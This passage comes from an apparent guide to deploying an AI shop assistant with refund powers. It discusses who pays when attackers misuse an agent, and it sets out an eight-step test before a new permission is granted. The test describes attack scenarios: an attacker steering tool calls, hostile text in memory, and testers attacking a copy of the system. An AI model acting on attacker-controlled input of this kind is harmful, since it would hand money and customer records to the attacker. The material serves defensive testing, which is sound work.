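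The online shop may have a similar incentive. Suppose a clerk who checks claims on outside sellers' goods would cost $3,000 a year and prevent $10,000 of false refunds. If the sellers would bear $9,000 of that loss and the shop only $1,000, hiring him would leave the shop $2,000 worse off, even though the shop and sellers together would be $7,000 better off. The shop is more likely to hire him if it has to repay the sellers for false refunds, or if the sellers pay part of his wages.

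The company that chooses an agent's default permissions may also not be the one harmed when an attacker misuses them. For example, Google chose the broad default account for agents on Vertex AI, but an attacker who took over such an agent could read the customer's files.

Who has to pay depends on the contract and the country. OpenAI's guide says that whoever deployed an agent "remains responsible for the outcome". It assigns some security duties to the company that runs the agent's platform, but leaves that company's customer responsible for deciding what the agent may access. The guide is a supplier's security advice, not a contract or a law. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal made the airline pay for its chatbot's mistake, but nobody had attacked the chatbot.

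The shop's owner therefore needs to check her agreements with the model provider, the payment provider, the sellers and any insurer, as well as local law, to find out who pays for a false refund or a stolen customer record. When she decides whether a defence is worthwhile, she should count customers' and sellers' losses as well as the shop's.

### A test before an agent gets a new permission

The owner can use this test before she lets the assistant issue refunds. If any step fails, she should either withhold the permission or narrow it and test again.

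1. **Need.** Name the job that requires the permission and the person responsible for it. The test fails if a narrower permission would do the same job.
2. **Input.** List everyone who can write something the assistant will read, including notes already in its memory. If it would have all three properties in Meta's rule, name the check that will supervise it.
3. **Largest loss.** Assume that an attacker controls every tool call. Calculate how much he could take before a person or an independent system has to make another decision. Include anything the assistant can write that a more powerful system will later load. The test fails if the shop, its sellers or its customers couldn't accept that loss.
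4. **Limits.** Call the refund tool directly, without the model. Try to refund $20.01, pay the same order twice, exceed the $500 total and send money to a different card. The payment service must reject every attempt.
5. **Attacks.** Have testers attack a copy of the whole system, with honest claims in the same test. The upper limit on the measured success rate must be below the attacker's break-even rate, and the assistant must still handle enough honest claims to be worth using.
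6. **Approval.** Put false $100 claims in the clerk's queue on a busy day. He must reject at least 80% of them.
7. **Recovery.** Stop the assistant while it is working, then revoke its credential separately. Check that the old credential no longer works, and try to reverse a test refund.
8. **Changes.** Write down what will trigger another test, such as a new tool, a different model, a higher limit or a new source of text.
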